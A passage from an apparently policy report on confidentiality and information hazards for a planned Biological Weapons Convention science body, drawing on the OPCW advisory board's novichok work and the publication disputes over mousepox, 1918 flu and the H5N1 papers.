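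A committee might manage well despite these gaps in the text. Experts who serve together for three years can develop sound habits, and most would probably agree if a respected Chair asked them to keep something to themselves. But their agreement would be voluntary, and under the draft a new Chair could take over every year. A committee without written rules could also disclose too little, since members who are unsure what they may say often say nothing. Under the same text, one committee might publish almost everything and another might produce reports too vague to use.

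States could fix much of this without amending the treaty. Rule 10 lets the Review Conference or the Meeting of States Parties change the regulations, and the experts may recommend changes.

### What had changed by August 2026

The Working Group marks informally agreed text in its draft yellow and formally agreed text green, as CBW Events' *WG9* (2026) explains. About half of the draft was green in December 2025, according to CBW Events, and the great majority was by August 2026. The draft kept its basic structure of two standing bodies, but several provisions that affect disclosure had changed by the August session.

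| Subject | October 2025 draft | Text before states in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Monitor, assess and report | Monitor, assess, identify, prioritise and report through the Review Group, at the request of States Parties |
| Choice of Chair | States choose, usually at their annual meeting | The Review Group chooses from its members (not settled) |
| Meetings | Review Group in person and online; Reporting Committee in person | Both in person in Geneva; the committee can also meet online informally |
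| Annual report | Reporting Committee reports to the Meeting of States Parties | Review Group reports to States Parties; Review Conference gets a five-year compilation |
| Experts' undertakings | Disclose conflicts of interest and give assurances of confidentiality | Submit a statement of conflicts of interest (not settled) |

The added task of prioritising could greatly help governments with little money decide what to deal with first. It would also produce a ranked list of dangers, which makes an attention hazard worse. The wording on requests could matter even more. If it requires a separate request for each subject, an expert who noticed a danger that no government had asked about would first have to reveal something about it to obtain a request. States may instead read the wording as covering anything within a broad topic they have already assigned.

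Sending reports through the Review Group respects the equality of states, because every government's expert can read them. But a smaller committee that knew the Review Group would see whatever it wrote might cut material before submitting a report, and the Review Group would not know what had been removed.

Moving the main meetings to Geneva makes closed sessions easier to keep private because nobody can listen in remotely. The informal online meetings are harder to keep private and would need secure arrangements that the October draft does not provide. South Korea wanted the text to keep mentioning these online meetings as part of an earlier compromise on meeting in person.

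The argument over conflicts of interest on 18 August shows how hard it would be to enforce a promise of confidentiality, although the United Nations transcript records nobody raising confidentiality in that debate. Delegates were discussing a sentence that asked each member of the Reporting Committee and of any temporary group to submit a statement on conflicts of interest to the Implementation Support Unit. Meyer repeatedly asked what would happen if someone lied, and whether the blame would fall on the expert or on the government that had nominated them. Germany's delegate recalled that earlier versions had dealt with the consequences, but negotiators had deleted that language. Russia saw no need for the paragraph, because a state's nomination was guarantee enough. India suggested making the statements voluntary, and Britain suggested that the chair of the body concerned could review the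 membership of anyone who gave a false one.

Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports and has sat on advisory committees, noted in *Picking up pace at the Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that experts take the process seriously even without formal penalties, because a false declaration can damage their reputation and lose them future roles and funding. A leak would presumably have the same consequences if someone could trace it. Tracing it would be difficult with 189 people in the room, and an expert who passed information to their own government might not lose any reputation at home.

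The rules on observers, misuse of knowledge and closed sessions seem to have caused less dispute. Meyer told delegations in February that the regulations contained only a few unresolved paragraphs. This suggests that delegations broadly accepted the October approach, though the wording of individual rules may have changed.

### What kind of report, and for whom

At the February session, some delegates spoke of "substantive" reports and others of "factual" ones, but nobody clearly distinguished the two, according to Guthrie's *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (CBW Events, 2026). Guthrie inferred from the context that a substantive report would include conclusions and recommendations, while a factual one would be a shorter summary of the discussion and the differing views.

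A factual report could pose a greater information hazard than one that makes recommendations, though it may be safer with diplomats who dislike being told what to do. A health ministry can act on a recommendation such as "governments should fund better tests for this group of diseases", and an attacker would learn fairly little from it. A summary of the discussion might omit the advice but still describe the danger and record which experts found it convincing. Much depends on who writes the summary, since a short one could also be too bland to help or harm anyone. Guthrie warned that fixing the form of reports too early could produce a poor style of reporting, and thought that delegates still had different ideas of how governments would use the results.

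The dispute over timing peaked on 18 August, partly by accident. Meyer asked whether he could remove the brackets from a paragraph on the committee's annual report. Nobody objected, and the words "for consideration by the Review Conference" became agreed text. For a while, the draft therefore had experts writing an annual report for a conference that meets every five years. South Korea, France, Panama and Britain then said that they had misunderstood or had not reacted in time.

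The United States tried to fix this by rewriting the next paragraph so that the committee would also report each year to the Meeting of States Parties. Britain, France and Germany supported the change. Panama's delegate said five years was too long to wait, and Singapore's delegate also wanted annual reports. Russia, citing Article XII, wanted the paragraph deleted, as did Cuba. Iran proposed that the committee give a consolidated report to the Review Group in the year before a Review Conference, and that the Review Group then send its own advice to the conference. Germany pointed out that the committee meets after the Review Group, so there might not be time for this.

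The speakers argued about timeliness and about how much power the annual meeting should have, and none cited dangerous information in defence of their position. But each proposal would have affected disclosure. Under the Russian position, a report might describe a danger up to five years after the experts first wrote about it, when a defence might exist and the facts might be widely known. Governments without their own experts would have had no warning during those years. The American version would have warned them promptly, in a document that would probably be public from the day it reached the meeting. Iran's version would have put another consensus body between the authors and the conference, which would have meant more readers and more chances to block a sentence.

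The next day's compromise, under which the Review Group reports every year, favours early warning. It leaves open whether the yearly report will be public and what powers the annual meeting will have. Those powers were still in dispute on 21 August, when Russia accepted a paragraph on replacing committee members except for the words "or at the meeting of states parties". If the annual meeting ends up with little authority, only the Review Conference may be able to correct a bad disclosure rule, and the experts could have to follow it for five years.

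### The tenth session

The United Nations' *Session Program* (2026) lists the Working Group's last scheduled session for 7 to 11 December. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026) reports that Guterres told delegates in a video message that biological weapons could cause a catastrophe from which the world would never recover. The final report was still a draft on the opening day.

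Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, said in August that he was optimistic about an agreement, but warned that without one the process could implode and leave states where they were in 2021. According to CBW Events, some individual delegates have begun to wonder whether another forum might work better. Guthrie considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol an obvious candidate. It bans the use of biological weapons, so scientific advice on investigating alleged attacks would fall within its scope. But it has no equivalent of Article X, so a science body set up under it would start without any treaty promise by members to share what they know.

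## How the chemical weapons body handles sensitive advice

States designing a science body for the BWC can study the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, which has been reporting since 1998, the year after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force. Like the planned Reporting Committee, the Board has 25 members who serve as independent experts. It works under detailed secrecy rules. In 2018 it had to advise governments on a little-known type of nerve agent soon after somebody had used one in an English city.

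### Secrecy rules written for inspections

OPCW inspectors visit chemical plants and military sites, where they may see things unrelated to weapons, such as a company's production process. Few governments would let them in without an assurance of confidentiality, which the treaty provides in its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually known as the Confidentiality Annex. Information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the Director-General, who heads the OPCW, judges that a leak could damage the state concerned or the working of the treaty.

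These tests protect secrets that have an owner, and many information hazards have none. But the OPCW (2017) policy that implements the annex also requires the Director-General to weigh whether disclosure could give "particular or selective advantage" to an individual, a state or any other body. That wording is probably broad enough for a Director-General to restrict a passage that would help a terrorist group. The policy also covers false information, presumably because a wrong figure about a company can hurt it as much as a right one. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard excludes false information.

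The policy has three levels of classification.

| Level | Effect of a leak | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Would harm the treaty's credibility or someone's interests | Routine confidential letters, general reports on verification |
| Protected | May cause substantial damage | Inspection reports, unpublished details of industrial processes |
| Highly Protected | Would cause serious damage | Samples and their analysis, plans of an inspected site |

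Inside the OPCW, staff see confidential material only if they need it for their work, whatever its classification level. But the treaty entitles every State Party to certain information about the others, so even a highly protected document may have to go to all of them. Governments must then protect it according to its level and, if asked, explain how they do so.

A state sets the classification level of the information it gives the OPCW, and nobody may lower that level without the state's written consent. The classification lasts indefinitely unless the state sets a limit. For documents written by OPCW staff, the author proposes a level and the Director-General decides. Even unclassified or declassified information is not made public until someone clears it for release, whereas practice under the BWC tends towards openness.

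A prompt investigation must follow if the Director-General sees signs of a confidentiality breach or a State Party alleges one. The Director-General can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a court can try them. Staff sign secrecy agreements that run for five years after they leave. The rules are much weaker for governments, which should cooperate with an investigation "to the extent possible". A special commission considers breaches that involve both a state and the OPCW.

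### The Board's own rules and habits

Members of the Board take on these duties personally. The OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011) requires them to deliberate in closed session, follow the Confidentiality Annex and the policy, and each sign a secrecy agreement with the Director-General. When they discuss confidential material, only staff whom the Director-General has specifically cleared may assist. The Director-General can dismiss a member for a breach of confidentiality. The BWC draft's confidentiality rule includes only one of these measures, the closed session.

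Observers need the Director-General's written approval, even those from governments with no expert on the Board. Board members must send formal messages to governments through the OPCW's staff, and they need permission for other formal communications. The rules, which date from 1998, allow an emergency meeting at less than the usual 30 days' notice. In February 2026, states were still disputing this kind of exception for the BWC's temporary groups.

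The Board adopts its reports by consensus and records minority views where members cannot agree on conclusions. According to UNIDIR, speakers with experience of such boards told the August 2026 meeting on the BWC's science body that recording dissent is often more useful than forcing agreement. The Board's reports go to the Director-General, who sends them with a written response to the Executive Council, the OPCW's smaller governing body (Tang and Curty, 2019, *Scientific Advisory Board Briefing to States Parties*, by the Board's chair and vice-chair). This lets one official check the reports for dangerous passages before governments see them, but that official could also suppress unwelcome advice.

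The OPCW publishes the Board's reports, although neither the terms of reference nor the rules require it. Its web page *Scientific Advisory Board* lists a report for each of the Board's 39 sessions from 1998 to 2025, along with many working-group papers and replies from the Director-General. From 2016 the Director-General also encouraged members to turn their advice into journal articles, to reach scientists who would not look for an OPCW document. Tang and Curty count 12 publications related to the Board between the start of 2018 and June 2019, on subjects including the treatment of nerve agent injuries and the storage of samples.

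This record is good evidence that experts nominated by rival governments can publish regularly on weapons for more than 25 years. It is weaker evidence that publishing this work is safe, because an attacker who learned something from a Board report would have no reason to disclose it.

### The nerve agents used in Salisbury

Before 2018 the Board had said very little in public about novichoks, a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly investigated. It discussed them in 2011 and mentioned them again in the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2012). According to an OPCW paper, a former Soviet scientist had written about the agents, but the Board had "insufficient information to comment" on their existence or properties. It made no specific recommendation to change the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals, since the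 general ban already covered any toxic chemical that someone might use as a weapon.

The Board was legally right. But those lists, known as schedules, determine which chemicals the OPCW routinely checks, so the new agents stayed outside its routine inspections. Saying little about the agents didn't keep them secret either, because their supposed structures had already appeared in open literature. The Board seems to have said little more because it knew little than because it wanted to conceal anything, though a government reading its advice in 2012 would have found little reason to prepare.

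On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) reports that Britain told the OPCW that Russia was highly likely to be involved, and that Russia rejected the accusation. At Britain's request an OPCW team took its own samples, and independent laboratories confirmed the British identification of the chemical. The OPCW classified its full report and published a short summary on 12 April that included this confirmation but didn't name the chemical.

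This arrangement came under strain within two days, when Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, publicly named a Swiss laboratory that had analysed samples. He said it had found traces of a different chemical, one that NATO countries had once held. Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) says the laboratory could neither confirm nor deny this because its contract with the OPCW bound it to secrecy. On 18 April the Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, explained to the Executive Council that a precursor of the other chemical had been in a control sample, unrelated to Salisbury, that the OPCW had prepared to check the laboratories' work.

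The episode shows a risk of tiered access, which is that someone with inside information can quote part of it to people who have seen only the summary, while those who could correct the quotation may have promised confidentiality. The OPCW had to disclose a detail of its quality control to rebut the claim. It did so in four days because its Director-General knew the facts and could speak for the organization. A BWC committee might need to reach consensus before responding. Penalties for staff were also of little use against a foreign minister.

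### What the Director-General asked and what the OPCW published

On 30 April Üzümcü asked the Board for advice on "new types of nerve agents". Two days later he published the whole request in the OPCW's *Request for Information from States Parties on New Types of Nerve Agents* (2018). He asked the Board to search scientific papers and patents for chemicals proposed as such agents, and to collect credible information on their properties, detection and treatment. He also asked it to assess technical factors relevant to preventing further use and to identify gaps in knowledge.

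The finished advice would have been the kind of compilation Esvelt worries about, even if it drew on no secret sources. Üzümcü's justification was that widely read journals were already speculating about the agents and that states needed facts to decide what to do. Publishing the request helped him ask all governments for information by the end of May, but it also let anyone see what the advice was likely to contain.

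Twelve members volunteered for the work. The OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board 2018* (2019) lists their advice by title and dates it 3 July 2018, nine weeks after the request. That is much faster than the annual cycle in the BWC draft.

The OPCW appears to have kept the advice itself off its website. The public list includes five earlier responses to requests from the Director-General, on subjects such as riot control agents, but not this one. The numbering of that session's working papers starts at two. The most likely explanation is that the OPCW withheld the advice deliberately, although it gives no reason on the list, and two papers from an earlier session are also missing.

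The public received only a summary of about a page and a half, published a year later in the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at its Twenty-Eighth Session* (2019). In it, the Board reported that it had identified several relevant families of chemicals, that it knew of no established peaceful use for them, and that there was almost no technical data on some of them. It recommended providing inspectors with detectors, protective equipment, training and medical countermeasures, giving laboratories reference data so that they could recognise the agents in a sample, and helping states strengthen their protection.

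A health ministry could learn from this that the danger was real and what to ask for, while an attacker would find no instructions. The full advice also lacked much of the information that defenders needed. The Board had found none of that information in open literature, and urged governments to share what they had with the OPCW in a way that minimised "any proliferation risk". The Board could not have filled this gap by being more open, because states held the knowledge. British and American health authorities released guidance for emergency services in July 2018 and January 2019.

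The 2019 summary also says that some new papers on the agents reached conclusions that seemed inconsistent with what was known about the Salisbury chemical. It does not identify the papers or the errors. Omitting them is sensible if a correction would give an attacker better data, but a doctor or chemist who relied on one of those papers would still not know that it was wrong.

### Adding the agents to a public list

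The Board had advised states to consider adding the new agents to the schedules. A schedule has to identify its chemicals so that companies know what to declare. States therefore had to either name the agents in a public treaty document, confirming that governments took them seriously as weapons, or leave them outside routine inspection. States don't seem to have debated the choice in those terms. The disagreement described in the 2019 OPCW report was about whether certain chemicals met the treaty's criteria.

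The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals to the schedules. Russia proposed five groups, some of them made up of individual chemicals. The Executive Council recommended the joint proposal in January 2019, but in February it failed to agree on Russia's because of the fifth group. After objections, both proposals went to the annual conference of all States Parties. The conference adopted additions in November 2019, and they took effect in June 2020. Kelle writes that the schedules had not changed since 1997, and describes the agreement as a "temporary island of cooperation" in a period of bitter disputes.

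Naming the agents was probably the right decision. Their supposed structures had already been published, and one of them had poisoned people in two incidents in Britain, the second of which was fatal. Whoever attacked the Skripals already knew the agents existed, but hospitals and laboratories lacked information about them, and the earlier worked example favours publication in that situation. Naming an agent also reveals much less than explaining how to make it. Listing a whole family gives wide legal coverage without showing which of its members would make effective weapons, so it is less useful to an attacker than a short list of individual chemicals.

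The proposals to add novichoks to the treaty's strictest schedule still gave away sensitive information. Until 2018 outsiders could not be sure whether novichoks were a real weapon or a defector's invention. The schedule covers the most toxic chemicals known to have been used or developed as weapons, along with their key precursors, so listing novichoks there confirms that they were real. The proposals also helped outsiders work out which agent had been used in Salisbury.

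Diplomats, meanwhile, needed more chemical detail to make decisions. The Board's secretary, Jonathan Forman, told members that newcomers had found diagrams of the molecules easier to follow than the long chemical names in the proposals. Members suggested considering diagrams for the published schedules too. They wanted to help officials who were not chemists, but any such improvement also helps other readers without a chemistry background.

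The OPCW was apparently more reserved about the word "novichok" than about the chemistry. According to Kelle, the word appears neither in the amended schedules nor in their supporting technical documents, although scientists and some governments use it freely. It suggests a Soviet origin, so leaving it out may have made agreement easier.

In August 2020, two months after the additions took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a novichok. The listing had evidently not stopped such attacks. It is also unlikely to have inspired this one, since the agents are hard to obtain and the poisoner presumably knew of them before the listing. Kelle concludes from these years that lists are a limited way of applying a general ban, and recommends that states reaffirm the ban itself.

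### The Board's work on AI

The OPCW has published its recent advice on AI much more freely. It held a conference on the subject with Morocco in October 2024, and a temporary working group of the Board started work in January 2025 (OPCW, 2025). The topic was delicate because a 2022 paper had described how an AI system for drug discovery could propose toxic molecules.

The group met informally in January 2025 and held its first official meeting in April (OPCW, *Summary of the First Meeting*, 2025). In June it met at an AI centre in Shanghai (OPCW, *Summary of the Second Meeting*, 2025). Outside speakers joined the third meeting, in September, and an annex to its summary names the participants (OPCW, 2025). Each summary came out two to three months after the meeting. The OPCW publicly released the final report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in March 2026.

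The OPCW also tried to explain AI to people new to it. The slides by Hotchkiss and Mousannif (2026), *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, start with what AI is and how a system built for one task differs from one with human-like intelligence.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the group held anything back. The public list includes no restricted version of the report. The group met at a host's AI centre and invited outside speakers, so it presumably worked mostly with material it could discuss openly. But members can leave a paragraph out of a draft without anyone else knowing, and the list contains no drafts to compare.

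### What would carry over to biology

Some of the OPCW's practices would be easy to copy and would not require inspectors. The BWC's experts could sign secrecy agreements, and states could make a breach of confidentiality a ground for dismissal. A committee could also write a public summary of sensitive advice, as the Board did in 2019.

Enforcement would be harder for the BWC, whose tiny secretariat would have to store restricted documents and investigate leaks on top of its existing work. The OPCW has an inspectorate, a verification division, an Office of Confidentiality and Security, and a Confidentiality Commission for disputes. It also has a Director-General, who appoints the Board, classifies documents and responds publicly when someone misquotes them. The BWC has no such official, and its draft divides authority among a Chair, the experts and the States Parties.

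The Board also began with an advantage that the BWC's body would lack. According to The Trench, a website on disarmament, negotiators of the chemical treaty first agreed on verification and then realized they needed to keep up with science. The Board's advice therefore has users inside the OPCW, such as inspectors who need to detect a new agent, and they can act on confidential recommendations. Under the BWC, governments would have to act on restricted advice themselves, and many of them have few specialists.

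The schedules have no exact biological counterpart. A chemical has a fixed structure, so a treaty can identify it precisely without describing how to make it. Organisms vary and evolve, and scientists can alter them, so a list of species would be much less precise. Governments would learn little about a new threat from the name of a familiar disease. A useful warning might have to describe how the organism had changed, and that description could come much closer to explaining how to make it than the name of a nerve agent does.

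## What happened when national boards tried to restrict publication

Officials and scientists have had to decide several times whether to publish alarming results about dangerous organisms. In the best-known disputes, the full paper eventually came out, and law and timing often influenced that outcome as much as how dangerous the paper was.

### From mousepox to a national board

In 2001 Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations published an unexpected result about mousepox, a virus related to smallpox. Critics feared that someone might try something similar with smallpox. Lewis and colleagues report that the Australian government thought publication was safer, largely because another laboratory might otherwise accidentally make a more dangerous virus. On this argument, other scientists most need the warning, and a confidential report to governments might never reach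 them.

In 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and US officials became much more nervous about published biology. *Scientific Openness and National Security After 9-11* (Harris and Steinbruner, 2005) describes how the White House considered limits on "sensitive but unclassified" findings. The Defense Department drafted a plan to review some unclassified papers before publication, then withdrew it after scientists protested.

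Scientific organisations offered to regulate themselves instead. In August 2002 the American Society for Microbiology, which published eleven journals, told its reviewers to alert the editor to any manuscript that someone might misuse. The journal would then hold the paper until its editor-in-chief had consulted the society's publication board. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) quietly adopted a similar procedure. In January 2003 thirty editors and scientists signed a statement saying that journals should change or reject papers whose potential harm outweighed their potential benefit.

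The microbiologist Stanley Falkow pointed out that the statement did not specify who would make that judgement or what counted as a threat. A PNAS editorial argued that nobody could define the forbidden papers in advance, because anything useful to terrorists would also be useful in stopping them. That is probably true, but without a definition each editor had to guess which papers were forbidden.

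The US National Research Council then published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004). *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015) credits the report with introducing the term "dual use dilemma". The report's committee thought that mandatory controls on information would impose a heavy burden and add little security. It preferred review by scientists and journals, although it recognised that researchers also share results at conferences and by email, often before any editor sees them. In March 2004 the US government responded by announcing the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The board could only advise, and it had no formal authority over industrial or classified research.

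### Two decisions in 2005

Before the board had met, a dispute broke out over a paper by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University. They had modelled an attack on the American milk supply to show where it was vulnerable and which safeguards would help most. In late May 2005, after PNAS had accepted the paper and journalists had received advance copies, the US Department of Health and Human Services asked the National Academy of Sciences not to publish it. Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the department, called the paper "a road map for terrorists".

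The Academy delayed the paper, met with officials, and published it in full on 28 June. Its president, Bruce Alberts, argued in an accompanying editorial that terrorists could already find the sensitive facts easily and that defenders would benefit from the analysis. During the delay, Wein described the problem in the *New York Times*. For a month, the public had the general idea and an official's warning that it was dangerous, but not the technical paper with its detailed case for better safeguards.

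The department could not have taken the matter to the NSABB before publication. The board first met two days afterwards, on 30 June, according to *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, published by the National Institutes of Health, which runs the board's office.

The board's first difficult paper came within months. Researchers had reconstructed the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, and the journal *Science* was about to publish their work when the health secretary, Michael Leavitt, asked for the NSABB's opinion. The board unanimously supported publication and asked for added text on the value of the research and the precautions taken. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, complained about the last-minute request in an editorial titled "Better Never Than Late". The board's approval gave the journal useful reassurance, but Kennedy said the journal would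 have published even against the board's advice, unless the government had classified the work.

### The advice to redact the H5N1 papers

In September 2011, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his team had made the H5N1 bird flu virus able to spread between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison had reached similar conclusions. The US government helped fund both researchers. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

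Fouchier publicly called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, an account of the dispute. Newspapers played up the remark. Some of the attention hazard therefore came from a scientist promoting a result before any board had tried to restrict it.

The journals' editors asked the NSABB for an opinion. In December 2011 it unanimously advised that the two papers be published only without the details needed to repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, a 2024 review, says the board's main reason was that it judged the benefits to science and public health too small to justify the security risk. The board still wanted the conclusion published. Until then nobody had known whether the virus could adapt to spread between mammals, and health officials needed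 to know that it could.

The board advised publishing the findings without the full details. Some readers had good reason to want those details, including laboratories that track flu viruses and people who develop vaccines. The board's chair said the advice was not meant to shut out anyone with a legitimate need to know. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts that the plan was therefore to print edited papers in March 2012 and give the full details to certain authorised researchers.

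### Why selective sharing failed

There was no agreed list of who should receive the details. Some of the laboratories with the strongest claim were in countries where H5N1 was killing poultry and occasionally people. Someone would have had to check the applicants, decide what they could pass on to colleagues, and explain to a health ministry why it had been refused. Harris and Steinbruner had warned in 2005 that no country or international body had a system for giving sensitive biological information only to qualified people and monitoring what they did with it. The board was relying on such a system in 2011, but there still wasn't one.

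American law also gave officials few options between publication and secrecy. A 1985 presidential directive keeps the results of federally funded basic research unrestricted unless the government classifies them. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that classification was impractical for the flu papers because the scientists had done the work in an unclassified setting. Redaction was legal only if officials used export controls.

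Export controls would have created a further problem. They generally exempt research that scientists intend to publish, but deliberately withholding part of a paper could forfeit the exemption for that part. The scheme was meant to help flu laboratories abroad, but sending them the withheld part might then have required a licence, possibly a separate one for each country.

Freedom-of-information law made it harder to restrict access to the papers. If a US agency had stored and distributed the full, unclassified papers, anyone could have requested a copy. The law has exemptions, but officials could not be confident that one would cover a scientific manuscript. The board's own files present the same difficulty, because its 2024 charter opens committee records to public inspection, subject to the same exemptions.

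Editors, peer reviewers and board members had also already read the manuscripts, and the audience in Malta had heard the main result. Editing the journal version could not retrieve the copies already distributed. Still, a few dozen professional readers pose a much smaller risk than everyone with an internet connection, so this objection was weaker than the legal ones.

A BWC committee would face some of these problems without the help of a funder like the NIH or a journal like *Science*. The Implementation Support Unit would have to keep the list of recipients. The 189 governments also have different laws on what officials must disclose, so a restricted annex might stay confidential in one country but be available to citizens on request in another.

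### The reversal

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) convened a technical meeting on the two studies. The authors presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. Participants favoured publishing both papers in full, but after a delay, and the authors revised their manuscripts.

The US health department then recalled the NSABB for a closed session on 29 and 30 March. The members read the new versions, questioned the authors and had a classified security briefing. They unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections.

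The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not let anyone do harm in the near term, and that the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous changes in viruses circulating in animals. They also worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding useful health information and would cooperate less on influenza. The minority thought Fouchier's paper could be used immediately to do harm. They doubted that natural viruses would evolve as the laboratory ones had, and feared that surveillance teams might spend their time looking for the wrong changes.

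The majority still supported withholding some information, and advised Fouchier to leave out any additional results that would make a more dangerous virus possible. They also set a demanding general test, under which research should be freely available unless someone could directly misuse it to create a serious risk soon, or unless the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it. A BWC committee could apply much the same test to a paragraph in a public assessment.

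It is hard to say what changed the members' minds, because the manuscripts, the evidence and the political setting had all changed since December, and some of the evidence was secret. The lack of a way to share the details selectively probably also mattered, because a member who would have chosen a restricted version in December had, in practice, only full publication or none to choose from by March. The majority and the minority agreed that the world urgently needed a secure way to share such information, and the board noted that many of the obstacles were legal. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained in a letter that soon became public that officials had arranged the meeting to produce its result.

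Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* noted that the board was only advisory and that the government had not yet decided. The health secretary accepted the new advice on 20 April, according to the NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. The papers appeared in May and June.

The benefits are still disputed. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed the literature on such research in January 2026. It found general agreement that the work had taught scientists something about how viruses spread, but disagreement over whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. American researchers now check the H5N1 viruses that infect dairy cattle for signs of adaptation to people. The majority had this kind of use in mind, but GAO does not say whether the 2012 papers helped.

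Journals seem to have learned that they should publish. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* finds that editors have almost always published such papers in full, usually after asking for more information about safety and security. In 2018, sixteen years after the first screening policies, a study on the synthesis of horsepox restarted the argument among scientists about who should decide. Coyne (2018), in *Horsepox*, introduced a set of opinion articles by two of the study's authors, its academic editor, and critics who wanted journals to review such work differently.

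### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier worked in Rotterdam, and the Dutch government, unlike the NSABB, had the legal power to control exports. It held that sending the paper to a journal abroad was an export of sensitive technical knowledge and required a licence. The rules exempted fundamental research, but officials treated this study as applied.

Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence, then applied under protest. Publishing without one could have meant up to six years in prison and a fine of about 102,000 dollars, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The Dutch government granted the licence in April 2012.

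The Erasmus Medical Center went to court anyway, hoping to establish that governments cannot require export licences for scientific papers. In September 2013 a district court sided with the government. The ruling meant that similar Dutch studies would also need a permit, CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported. (Osterholm directs CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota with its own news service.) In the summer of 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling. It found that because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it, there was nothing left to decide, and the lower court should not have heard the case.

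After three years of litigation, the courts had not settled whether a government may require a license for a scientific paper. Fouchier had avoided prosecution by complying, but this also left no dispute for a court to rule on. Other researchers remained uncertain, and some may have avoided the subject as a result.

The case could matter for the BWC's experts. If a draft paragraph counts as controlled technical knowledge, a member in the Netherlands who emails it to 24 colleagues abroad may be exporting it to many countries. The fundamental-research exemption might apply, or an official might be lenient because the treaty promises scientific exchange. But it would be safer for States Parties to agree on how export rules apply to drafts before a member needs legal advice.

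### Germany's committees

After the H5N1 dispute, Germany's largest research funder, the German Research Foundation, and its national academy, the Leopoldina, set up a joint committee on security-relevant research. The committee encourages universities and institutes to form local ethics committees, which advise scientists who are worried about a project, but it does not approve or ban papers. The two organisations' guidelines allow researchers to delay a result, leave part of it out or, in exceptional cases, not publish it, but the decision is normally theirs.

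In 2014 the German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, proposed a national commission, established by law, that scientists would have to consult about the most worrying work. Parliament did not create it. The voluntary committees are close to the laboratory, so they can raise a concern while a scientist is still planning the work. Their discussions are mostly private, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often they have changed a paper.

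### US policy since 2025

The United States has also moved its controls to an earlier stage. On the day the NSABB met to reconsider the flu papers, the government released a policy for reviewing risky projects it funded. It paused funding for certain experiments in 2014 and issued further rules in 2017 and 2024. Imperiale and Casadevall wrote in 2015 that the debate had largely shifted from biosecurity, which includes deliberate misuse, to biosafety, which concerns accidents.

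A May 2025 executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, called for stricter rules and gave officials 120 days to replace the 2024 policy. They missed the deadline. That September, Britschgi (2025) reported that advocates of tighter control feared the administration was backing away from its promises.

The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which broadly means work that makes a biological agent more harmful. A new independent body is to review proposals that come close to falling under the ban. The prohibited outcomes include reconstituting an extinct agent if the consequences could be seriously harmful. The 1918 reconstruction, whose publication the NSABB unanimously supported, would therefore probably not get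 federal funding today.

The policy is much less strict about publication. It suggests that journals consider stricter review for such papers, and if a journal asks, authors must describe the precautions they took. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by the health department's preparedness agency, says that the government does not intend to impede publishing. The government has more power over a paper when it funds the research than when a journal is about to publish it. A grant may require a scientist to manage sensitive information or to warn a publisher before submitting a manuscript, and breaking the terms can mean losing federal life-science funding for up to five years.

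The policy's definition of harm also includes "information hazard," so officials can count the danger of what an experiment would reveal when they decide whether to fund it. The definition does not specify how to measure that danger, which is what the NSABB's members disagreed about in 2012.

The critics include the American Society for Microbiology, whose journals were among the first to screen manuscripts. The society said the broad categories would impede the country's response to infectious disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. In September 2026, the affected NIH research was still on hold until the agency set its own requirements, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. The government had until mid-October to establish the new review body, which must publish a yearly report on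 its recommendations, omitting anything that could compromise national security. Once published, these reports may be a closer model for the BWC than any of the disputes over papers.

The policy gives the NSABB no role. US law still requires the board to exist, but in September 2026 NIH listed only five voting members out of a possible 25, so three people would be a quorum. The last listed meeting was in November 2024. The charter on NIH's website dates from April 2024 and runs for two years unless renewed, so the board's formal status is unclear.

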